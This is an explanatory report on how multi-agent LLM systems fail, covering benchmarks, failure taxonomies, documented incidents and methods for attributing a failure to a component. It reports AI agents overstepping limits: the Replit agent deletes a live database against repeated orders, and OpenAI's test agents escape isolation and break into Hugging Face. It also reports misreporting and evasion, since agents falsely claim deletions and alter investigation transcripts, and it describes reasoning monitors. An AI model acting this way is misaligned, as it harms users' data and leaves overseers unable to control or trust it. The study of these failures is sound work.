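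Failures to recover from a mistake appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. A high figure is expected almost by definition, since a debate that recovers from its mistakes usually ends with the right answer. Problems with how the models reached agreement, including the pressure to conform described earlier, appeared in 83.4%.

The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative, because 91.2% of those also contained an error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, while a lasting misunderstanding of the question appeared in 8% of the successful ones and 60% of the failed ones. The researchers conclude that successful and failed debates differ in whether agents correct their mistakes, not in whether they make them. The figures fit that conclusion, although a misunderstanding is "lasting" only if it goes uncorrected, so the category again includes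 part of the outcome.

Letting the debating agents retrieve documents cut their failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require facts from several sources. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference. All the agents ran on open-weight models, some small and old, such as Llama-3.2-3B, so stronger models may recover more often.

### Failures outside the conversation

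Execution traces of agents talking to each other can give a narrow view of what breaks. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from public reports on GitHub, where developers share code and discuss faults, and sorted them into 65 types. By their mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures are of types with no counterpart in MAST. When they read 50 failures more closely, the figure was 78%.

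The papers mostly describe faults in planning and reasoning, while the GitHub reports cluster around tool calls, outside services and infrastructure. It can be hard to tell the cause from the symptom. An agent may keep repeating a failed request because it ignores the error message, in which case it needs a limit on retries. Or its request may be valid but fail because the outside service has changed, in which case the connection needs to be updated.

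The two lists differ partly because Li and colleagues include single agents and MAST does not. Developers are also more likely to report a crash than a plausible wrong answer. The GitHub evidence ends in August 2025, so it can't show whether newer models have changed the pattern.

One such failure is the loss of saved data. Companies often run software in containers, sealed packages that the hosting platform can stop and replace at any time. Replacing a container erases anything saved only inside it. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph, a popular toolkit. Not all of them use several agents. Of the 265 that need to keep conversations, paused work or memories, 37.4% lose them when the program restarts and 41.5% lose them when the platform replaces the container.

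Suppose the lift company's pipeline pauses each renewal offer until a manager approves it. If the system doesn't save its progress and the platform replaces the container overnight, the waiting offers may be gone in the morning, even though every component worked as designed. If the system does save its progress, it may repeat the last step after an interruption and send the customer the offer twice.

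LangGraph and the platforms also have conflicting default settings. LangGraph's production server can take up to 180 seconds to finish running work after a request to stop, but Docker, a common container platform, kills the program after 10 seconds. The researchers could check this setting in eight deployments, and all eight had the problem.

Mastouri and colleagues based most of these results on reading code and configuration files, then tested 12 systems by causing restarts and similar events. Fourteen of the 16 predicted failures occurred, and all seven protections they expected to hold did. They also found 122 repairs by developers, only about two-thirds of which fully fixed the problem. The sample consists of public projects with deployment files, so some may never have had real users, and companies may configure their own systems more carefully. Benchmarks would usually miss this failure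 because they don't involve restarting the machine during a test.

### What newer models still get wrong

Two studies from 2026 suggest that several of the main MAST failures persist in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the MAST labels to its own investigating agents, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Repeated steps were the most common failure on all three models, but incorrect verification best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, a much wider gap than in the MAST data.

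*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,500 runs in which agents acting for different people or organisations had to cooperate or negotiate by message. Each agent had private documents, and none could complete the task alone. The agents ran on some of the strongest models available, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

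No agent in these runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though some did repeat calculations. If one agent wrongly reported that it could not access a website, the others accepted this and stopped trying.

Other MAST failures also reappeared:

- **Stopping too early.** Lead agents often submitted their work before the agents they had contacted replied, and did so more often in larger teams.
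- **Repeating steps and failing to finish.** Some teams kept asking each other for information that was unavailable and never submitted anything.
- **Guessing instead of asking.** Agents often contacted nobody unless the task named who held the missing document. One legal report listed an expert's report as "not provided" when another agent had it and nobody had asked.
- **Ignoring requirements.** Limits such as a maximum price sometimes disappeared when one agent passed a task to another.

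Shekkizhar and colleagues designed their scenarios to expose failures, and agents that cannot see each other's files have a harder job than the agents in ChatDev. The results therefore show that these failures still happen with strong models, but not whether they are as common as in 2025. Measuring that would require running the same tasks in the same frameworks with old and new models, which neither study did. There is also less evidence on the rarer MAST failures, such as restarting a conversation or overstepping a role, so newer models may have mostly stopped behaving in these ways.

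## What damage has been documented outside benchmarks?

Several incidents often cited as failures of multi-agent systems involved only one agent, which had too much access. Two of the cases below involved several agents. One was a laboratory test in early 2026, in which researchers provoked most of the harm. The other was OpenAI's incident of July 2026, in which agents that were supposed to work separately broke into another company's systems.

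| Case | Who or what took part | Harm | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test, early 2026 | Six agents and twenty researchers | Broken e-mail access, leaked messages, wasted computing | The researchers |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hundreds of agents | Break-ins at two companies | OpenAI, plus a short outside review |
| Replit, July 2025 | One agent | A deleted database, later recovered | The customer |
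| Amazon's cloud business, December 2025 | One coding tool | One service interrupted, reportedly for 13 hours | Unnamed insiders, whom Amazon disputes |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | One AI tool and an engineer | An outage of unknown size | Amazon |

### A live test with six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines, e-mail accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, messaging and lasting memory. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. All six could use their tools without restriction and rewrite their own standing instructions. Each agent had an owner, but other people and agents could also message it.

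The researchers wanted to find out which failures were possible, not how often they happen. Ten of their eleven main cases are successful attacks or other failures, and the other is useful cooperation. They also describe five attempts that did not go as planned. Several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded, and not every unsuccessful attempt was recorded, so the cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

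The longest-running failure began when a researcher who owned neither agent told two of them, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

This was the fourth attempt to start a loop. In the first, Ash had to watch its files until nothing changed, and it sensibly stopped after about three minutes. In the second, it started two background programs that would never end and reported that the setup was complete. In the third, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare. Ash diagnosed the confusion correctly but did not intervene, and Flux resolved it after about six minutes.

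The nine-day exchange cost little, using about as many tokens as Kim and colleagues' scaling study allowed for a dozen attempts at a task. It is still worrying because the instruction had no end point and no automatic limit stopped the exchange. The same request could become expensive before an owner noticed if the agents wrote longer messages or called paid services.

Unsafe practices also passed from one agent to another. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to it in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with special rules. Under the rules for one holiday, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, so it sent Flux a manipulative e-mail. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

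Without being asked, Ash then sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, and explained what the document was for. This may have given the researcher a way to control a second agent, although the paper reports no harmful act by Jarvis as a result. The system lacked a rule about who may change an agent's instructions. Ash's memory linked to a document that someone other than Ash's owner controlled, and Ash did not check it for changes.

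Two other agents, Doug and Mira, correctly rejected a false claim but reinforced a bad way of checking it. A researcher posing as their owner e-mailed them that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents checked by asking the Discord account, but an impostor in control of it would have given the same reassurance. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as support, but as with voting, agreement adds little when both sides rely on the same faulty check.

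Contact between agents also helped at times. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two worked out why Doug's first instructions failed on Mira's machine. In another case, a researcher asked both to move a file, and Mira complied while Doug refused. When the agents later posted summaries of their work, Doug warned that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests. Communication between agents can therefore spread caution as well as carelessness, but the test doesn't show which is more common.

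Some failures of single agents would matter more in a larger system. A researcher changed his or her Discord name to that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In their existing channel, Ash detected that the account number had not changed and refused to obey. In a new private channel, where Ash did not have the history from the first, it accepted the name and deleted its memory files on request.

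On another occasion, Ash reported that it had deleted a secret e-mail, but it had only wiped its own connection to the mailbox, and its owner could still read the message online. A later component that received Ash's report would have had no obvious reason to check whether the message was gone.

The harm was real but limited. The owner had to set up Ash's e-mail again, and Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 e-mails and the text of nine. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as the owner got Ash to e-mail its contacts a false accusation against a man named after Haman, the villain of the Book of Esther. Several recipients wrote back within minutes to ask about it. The most sensitive data leaked in the test, a social security number and bank details, belonged to an invented person.

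The study is strong evidence that these failures are possible, since the researchers published the Discord logs. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the attackers knew the systems well, the software was at an early stage, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. Shapira and colleagues also found that the agents usually asked people for detailed instructions instead of acting on their own.

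### OpenAI's missed warnings

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They cooperated without permission and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

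| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | One OpenAI team sees early signs of the unauthorised behaviour |
| 5 July | Security staff begin responding to an outage that the agents had caused, and the tests later resume |
| 11–12 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
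| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

OpenAI therefore had a warning roughly seven weeks before the alert that led to the discovery. The people who led the response in early July did not know that the agents had found a way to communicate, or why this mattered. They dealt with the security weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed. The break-in at Hugging Face happened within a week.

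One team at OpenAI noticed the early signs, but their full meaning was not conveyed to the group that had to decide what to do, much as the scan never reached the reviewer in the contract pipeline. Better monitoring alone would not have fixed the problem at OpenAI, since the signs had already been seen.

These tests were also unmonitored, although OpenAI already used software that searches models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because it is based on the system OpenAI had in August, not the one available in July, and the company had used hindsight to improve the monitors it applied in its investigation.

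Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company says it is also clarifying who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Restart approval seems particularly relevant here, because the tests resumed before anyone in charge understood what the agents had been doing.

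OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards to see what the models could do, so the incident doesn't measure how its products behave for customers. In a test the company built afterwards, ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. That is the company's own result, but it suggests that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal.

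The incident was also an unusual multi-LLM failure because OpenAI had not enabled communication between these agents, so formally they were not a system. Any list of components and permitted links would have been wrong by the time the harm occurred. OpenAI identifies the agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals as one of four patterns behind the incident, which makes this the closest of the five cases to an error cascade between models. The company now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

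The public record depends heavily on OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that when executives at other AI companies pressed for details in July, the company promised a technical report but gave no date. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still going on. The report came out about five weeks after the company announced its involvement.

The security company CrowdStrike advised on OpenAI's investigation. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, conducted a separate one. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes the limits of the separate investigation. The outside team had six days and covered a narrow part of the episode. The investigators had so many records that they relied on AI agents to read them, and those agents sometimes missed evidence or confidently gave wrong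 answers. The OpenAI agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined.

The company's account of the main dates and the failure to pass on the May warning is probably reliable, because these are embarrassing admissions. Detailed claims about what particular agents did, and why, deserve more caution. A company without METR's expertise would find such an investigation even harder.

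### One agent with too much access

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Lemkin had spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an application with the agent, which builds programs from requests in ordinary language. According to SaaStr's post-mortem, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

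Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, eleven times in capital letters. The agent deleted the data anyway and falsely told him that he could not recover it. He restored it himself. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible but inaccurate account of its own actions.

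A more useful explanation is that Replit used a single database for both testing and live data. SaaStr, which had never imagined that the two would be the same, asks whether it was partly at fault. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit began separating test databases from live ones, improved its recovery tools and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Masad also promised a refund and an internal investigation, according to NDTV.

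The customer documented the deletion and the company admitted it, so the evidence for it is good. The retellings are less reliable. Huang (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that the agent invented four thousand user records to cover the damage. Lemkin did complain publicly about fake data, but SaaStr's post-mortem doesn't mention the four thousand records.

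The second case is a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. One of its services went down after an engineer let the company's coding tool, Kiro, work on a problem. The Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that the tool had chosen to delete and rebuild an environment. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that the AI tools had the same permissions as human operators and that AWS did not require a second person to review their changes.

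Amazon disputes that this was an AI failure. It blames user error, specifically misconfigured access rights, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Only one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, went down in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. It has since required a colleague's review for access to live systems.

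Both accounts may be partly right, because the tool may have chosen a destructive action and the access rights may have allowed it to carry that action out. Amazon's point about other tools is fair, but an ordinary tool would usually need a person to tell it to delete something. Amazon's remedy also supports the view that the missing control was a limit on what one engineer and one tool could do without anyone else checking.

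The Financial Times reported at least two outages, but Amazon disputes the second as well. Amazon initially replied that it had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", according to The Decoder, and its published correction calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Outsiders can't settle the matter because AWS never released its internal report on the December interruption, and the newspaper's account relies on four unnamed people, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes.

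Huang adds the case of a researcher at Meta who let an OpenClaw agent sort her e-mail. She had told it to suggest what to delete and take no action until she agreed. The agent lost that instruction from its memory and began deleting messages in bulk. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it continued until she shut down the program by hand. Huang's account is second-hand, but it illustrates the difference between asking an agent to stop and having a control that stops it.

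None of these three cases shows an error passing from one model to another, and they can't show whether a team of agents would have done better or worse. A separate reviewer might have blocked the deletion of Lemkin's database, or it might have approved the command because it could not tell that the database was live.

These cases show that an instruction is a weak way to limit a component. Lemkin repeated his instruction eleven times, and the agent still deleted the live data. It could not have done so without access to that data. The same is true of every component in a larger system, so giving them all the same access creates more places where a wrong decision can do damage. Human approval also has limits. Huang points out that a person may approve each small step without ever approving the overall result.

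### Wrong advice that an engineer followed

An error can also spread through a person who trusts it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes one outage that lasted six hours and prevented customers from checking out, using their accounts or seeing prices.

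Amazon says that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company says that no AI-written code was involved in any of the incidents. It has since updated its internal guidance.

This was a small error cascade in which the tool turned an outdated wiki page into advice, and the engineer's use of that advice harmed the website. The engineer may have done each step correctly, like the calculator in the contract pipeline. If the advice had shown the date of the wiki page, the engineer might have checked it. A second AI tool that read only the advice would probably not have helped, because nothing in the advice would have shown that the page was old.

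Amazon doesn't say which outage this was, how long it lasted or what it cost, so the six-hour outage and the sales lost in it can't be attributed to the wiki error. The company also refers only to "an AI tool", which could have been one model or several, for instance one that searched for documents and another that wrote the answer. So it's unclear whether the case involves a multi-LLM system.

Other reports give AI a larger role. Wharton reports that internal documents mentioned a trend of incidents linked to changes made with the help of generative AI. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that someone quickly deleted a reference to AI from the documents. Fortune (2026) describes an internal e-mail in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly planned to have AI-assisted changes by less experienced engineers go to more senior ones for approval. Amazon says the claim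 of new approval requirements is false.

Some of this disagreement may come from different ways of counting. If an engineer plans a change with an AI tool but writes the code by hand, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. That doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Amazon said that only one incident involved AI-assisted tooling of any kind. The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The report of the wiki error is fairly reliable, because Amazon had little reason to invent it.

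### Why there are so few public cases

None of the cases above involves a business pipeline in which one model's mistake passed through other models and reached a customer. Such failures may be happening unreported. Companies investigate incidents privately, and the cause can be embarrassing or useful to an attacker. Amazon says it has formally reviewed its own errors for more than two decades, yet it kept its report on the December interruption internal. Unless the law requires disclosure, a company usually decides how much to reveal and when.

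Huang cites the MIT AI Agent Index, which examined 30 leading agents and found that the developers of 25 had published no internal safety evaluations and that 23 had no third-party testing. These figures cover safety tests, not incidents, but a developer that publishes no test results seems unlikely to volunteer a detailed account of a failure.

A company may also be unable to reconstruct what happened. According to Huang, nearly 80% of organisations using autonomous AI cannot trace in real time what their systems are doing or who is responsible. The figure is second-hand, and a company that can't follow an agent live may still have logs to read later. Without logs, it can tell that an offer had the wrong price but not which component introduced the error.

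How an incident is labelled also affects the count. The AWS interruption is an AI incident in the Financial Times' account and user error in Amazon's, so whether a public list of AI incidents included it would depend on which account the editors accepted. The same problem arises whenever a person approves a model's mistake, because the company can truthfully record that a person made the final decision.

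Public cases are also likely to be the ones that are easy to notice, such as a deleted database or a website that stops taking orders. If the lift company offers a renewal at €45,000 instead of €58,500, the customer may just sign. The company might never discover the error, or it might blame a salesperson months later. Even a customer who spots a mistake in an offer cannot know that several models prepared it.

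Serious damage from these systems may still be uncommon, which would be a less worrying explanation for the small number of public incidents. The companies that Pan and colleagues studied limited their agents, but the study excluded companies that had withdrawn failed agents, so it could easily have missed the worst cases. There would also be few public incidents if companies rarely recognised or reported failures.

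## Can anyone tell which component failed?

People can tell only roughly which component failed, and only if someone recorded the run in detail. On the first benchmark for this problem, the best automatic methods of 2026 identify the right component in about 70% of failed runs and the exact step in about half. On much longer runs, they identify the exact step about a quarter of the time.

### What an operator must record

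An operator needs a component inventory that lists each component's model, version, instructions, tools, permissions, and place in the system. It has to keep old entries, because the operator can't explain a run from March using instructions rewritten in May.

The operator also needs an execution trace, the record of messages, tool calls and outputs from one run. With the misread discount, each further kind of record answers another question:

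| The log contains | What an investigator can learn about the €45,000 offer |
|---|---|
| The final e-mail | The price the customer received |
| Every component's output as well | "25%" first appears in the reader's text |
| Every component's input as well | The scan has "2.5%", so the reader misread it |
| Which output each later step used | The price and the approval both rest on that one text |
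| Each component's model, version, instructions and permissions | Which other offers the same version of the reader prepared, and whether the reviewer could have opened the scan |

A log that records only outputs doesn't show whether the contract really did say 25%. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at 184 published failures with such logs and judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them. They then collected 220 failures with full traces. An agent that searched these traces found the right step 30% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 19% without the components' inputs, and to 17% without both the inputs and the description of the system.

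Collecting the inputs can be simple. Chen and colleagues did it without rewriting the agents, by putting a small program between the agents and the models to copy every request and reply. To trace a value to its origin, an investigator also needs to know which message a component used. Zhou and colleagues describe each message by an identifier, a sender, a receiver, a task, a version and a time. A later step could record the identifiers of the messages it relied on.

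A system can give a correct final answer even when one of its components has failed. Yu and colleagues point out that different patterns of accepting and correcting errors can produce the same result. A company may not learn that its reader often errs until it replaces the component that had been correcting the reader's mistakes.

In business systems, detailed traces often contain confidential information, because they record whatever the components read. The components must also be unable to edit the traces, as OpenAI's agents did with some of theirs in the Hugging Face incident.

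### The first benchmark

Failure attribution means working out which component, at which step, caused a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned the two questions into a benchmark called Who&When. They call an error decisive if correcting that one action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have made the run succeed. Write Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one. An error by agent i at step t in run τ is decisive if

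Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with the action of agent i at step t corrected) = 0

If several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

The benchmark has 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems for particular tasks, and people designed the remaining one, a team of five agents called Magentic-One. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

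GPT-4o was the investigator and used three methods. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step was best for naming the step, with 14.2% accuracy, but picking a step at random would have scored 11.6% on the same average. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

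They did better when their verdicts were taken together across many failures. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault, so an operator could learn which component to improve even when many individual verdicts were wrong.

### The best results of 2026

Some of the early weakness came from the prompts. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the log and reminded GPT-4o of the annotators' guidelines, which raised its step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 6% to 24%.

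Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, reran ten methods on current models and added their own. Their method works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur. It then gives the model the steps it traced in detail, with a short outline of the rest. In the contract pipeline, it would follow the price and the "25%" back to the reader's text.

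*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the highest scores, apparently also on Who&When. It filters the trace before applying an existing method.

| Study | Failed runs | Average steps per run | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, best of 2025 | Who&When | 22 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | Who&When | 22 | 66.3% | 46.7% |
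| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | Apparently Who&When | 22 | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA | 156 | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The rise since 2025 is real but somewhat overstated, because Luo and colleagues gave their models the correct answer to each Who&When task, while the 2025 figures average over tests with and without it. Stronger models alone are not enough. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the exact step in only 2 of the 58 Magentic-One runs when asked to read the whole log at once. On *CatchBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 45.2%, and repeated runs with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%.

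Accuracy was lower on long traces. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures in which the original error came a median of 48 steps before the end. Five existing methods found the exact step in 30% to 36% of Who&When cases but in 3% to 13% of these. The tasks also differ, so length may not explain the whole drop. The paper's own method reached 24.1%, about the same as Luo and colleagues' method.

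When two people independently labelled the same long run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. A score of 24% is therefore better than it sounds. Naming the right agent in 52% of cases is only about 12 percentage points better than always blaming the role most often at fault in each source of tasks, which would score 40.3%.

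A method can also look skilled when it is only guessing from a step's position. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the best result in the original Who&When paper on one part of the data was worse than always naming the last step. Several later systems clearly beat simple position rules like this one.

A company that designs its own system should expect lower accuracy than the published figures. Luo and colleagues' method requires information about how the agents are organised, and they tested it only on systems whose agents delegate work or share a group chat. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that two methods that rely on expected patterns of dependence or error spread identified the responsible agent less accurately on some longer traces, possibly because they miss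 failures that don't fit those patterns.

### When there is no single culprit

Suppose the lift company gives the reviewer the scan, and the reviewer still approves the wrong price. The reader misread the discount and the reviewer missed the mistake, and either could have prevented the bad offer. Who&When and LongRCA would both attribute the failure to the reader, where the error began. Chen and colleagues would attribute it to the reviewer, because the run was recoverable until the reviewer, whose job was to catch such errors, let this one through. The same answer can therefore be scored as correct on one benchmark and wrong on another.

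Testing the two components separately does not settle which one failed. Suppose the offer is wrong only if both the reader and the reviewer err, and each would err again 30% of the time if it repeated its step. If only the reader repeats its step, the reviewer's mistake stays in place and the chance of a wrong offer falls by 70 points, from 100% to 30%. The chance falls by the same amount if only the reviewer repeats its step. These two effects add up to 140 points, but if both repeat their steps, the chance falls by only 91 points, from 100% to 0.3² = 9%.

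Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, divides the blame with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint result. It averages a component's effect over the case where the other's mistake stands and the case where the other also tries again. The reader's share is

½ × (1 − 0.3) + ½ × (0.3 − 0.09) = 0.455

The reviewer's share is the same, and the two add up to 0.91. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 in a simulated failure of this kind. When the split is equal, the choice of which component to repair first depends on the cost of each repair and how many other offers it would improve.

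Real failures can be harder to attribute. When Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases, they found the official label uncertain in 14. In one run, the orchestrator told the web agent to click a control that did not exist, and the web agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In nine of the 14 cases, the system had abandoned one plan and started another, and each attempt could have its own decisive mistake. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. These percentages are rough because there were so few cases, but some of the low accuracy on this benchmark probably comes from its labels.

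### Replacing one step and running the rest again

A more direct test is to restore the system to its state just before a suspect step, change the action taken there and let the run continue. In the contract pipeline, the investigator would change the reader's "25%" to "2.5%" and see whether the offer came out right.

A single rerun can succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore ran each correction five times and also repeated the original action five times from the same point. They score a correction as

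repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

One study took 62 failed runs by single agents in the simulated back office of an online shop and asked 13 models to propose one corrected action for each. Restarting from a random step with no correction succeeded 27.7% of the time, so the study needed to compare the corrections with that baseline. Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51.3 points, though no difference between any two models was statistically significant. Five of the failures were not fixed by any model.

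Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a successful repair may not identify the original cause. In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete e-mail about compensation. Nine models rewrote the e-mail, and each rewrite worked in four or five of five reruns. Three others went back nine steps and had the agent look up an order, and each of these changes worked in one to three of five reruns. Because either kind of change could rescue the run, the test did not identify a single step as the cause.

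Ma and colleagues ran this kind of test on Magentic-One, changing the orchestrator's plan or its instructions and rerunning three times. About 18% of the reruns succeeded on the harder sets of tasks and 28% on the easier set. Between 29% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because an agent could not carry out the new instruction. For example, the web agent was told to jump to the bottom of a page but could only scroll one screen at a time. After the researchers enabled it to jump to the bottom and improved its handling of PDF files, three of the inconclusive cases became solvable.

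Some failures may have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that replay could confirm such a step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Across benchmarks, the share ranged from 0% to 87.4%.

Testing every step takes a lot of computation. With five reruns and five controls per step, testing a 156-step run takes 1,560 partial reruns, about as much work as 785 complete runs. Testing the five-step contract pipeline takes 50 partial reruns, as much work as 30 complete runs. The company would also need a dummy mail server to keep the tests from sending the customer 50 offers.

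Investigators can save money by using the log to pick out suspect steps before rerunning any. Luo and colleagues' method uses about 22,000 tokens on a long run. When Chen and colleagues reran only the suspect steps, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, a small gain for the extra work. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) proposes a cheaper test that changes the model's input at one decision and checks only that decision. The result isn't affected by later steps that diverge for unrelated reasons, but it can't show that the whole task would have succeeded.

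### How much companies can reconstruct

Huang quotes a figure for organisations that cannot trace their AI in real time, but it does not show how many keep full inputs or an inventory. Readers should find out who answered the survey and who paid for it before relying on the figure, because a company that sells monitoring software benefits from a high number.

Ma and colleagues could not rerun the published failures from Who&When or MAST, because those logs contain the agents' messages but not the state needed to restart a run. They had to run the tasks again, and adding checkpoints (saved states from which a run can resume) took considerable engineering work. Researchers collected those logs specifically to study failures, so logs that a company keeps mainly for billing or security may well contain less.

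Some toolkits, including LangGraph, provide checkpoints, but Mastouri and colleagues found that many systems built with LangGraph lose their saved data when they restart.

### When a supplier changes the model

A detailed log can still be misleading if it doesn't identify the exact model. Suppliers often let customers request a model by a general name, and the supplier then chooses which version responds. Ma and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by reporting dated versions, such as GPT-5-chat-20250807. A company that logs only "GPT-5" can't tell from its records whether two runs a month apart used the same model.

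Suppose the supplier updates the reader's model overnight. The contract gives the discount as "2,5%", with a decimal comma. The old version converted this to "2.5%", but the new one copies it exactly. The extractor, which has only received decimal points before, drops the comma and passes on 25%. The reader's text is accurate, and the extractor had worked for months. Someone who saw only this run would probably blame the extractor. If the log included model versions, the company could see that the errors began on the day of the update.

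An update also makes replay harder to interpret. If the company repeats a failed run unchanged and it now succeeds, the reason could be the new version or chance. Shah notes that models on a supplier's servers can give different answers to the same input even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A model on the company's own machine can repeat a run exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. Shah's software reports how often replayed actions match the originals, but *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticizes Shah's paper for not giving this figure.

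The company can check for unannounced changes every week by running a fixed set of old contracts with known prices. The set has to be fairly large. If an update raises the reader's error rate from 1% to 4%, a test on 20 contracts will show no errors 44% of the time. With 100 contracts, the new version would make four errors on average and the old version one. Most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal benchmark, so they would have to assemble such a set first.

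## Which checks stop an error from spreading?

A check stops an error only if it compares a component's output with evidence from elsewhere and can hold the output back. Many systems only make the comparison. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, and in 31% of them something flagged a deviation but no response removed the faulty information. By their count, the controls that could have detected most of the faults were an independent judge that reads the unused evidence, a definition of the task fixed at the start, and a new observation of the outside world.

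Applied to the misread discount in the contract pipeline, the common checks differ a great deal:

| Check | Effect on the €45,000 offer | Main cost | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data format | None, since 25% is a valid percentage | Very low | A wrong value in the right form |
| Test against last year's invoice | Stops it | Someone has to write and maintain the test | Errors nobody expected |
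| Second model as reviewer | Stops it if the reviewer sees the scan and reads it correctly | At least one more model call | Errors that both models make |
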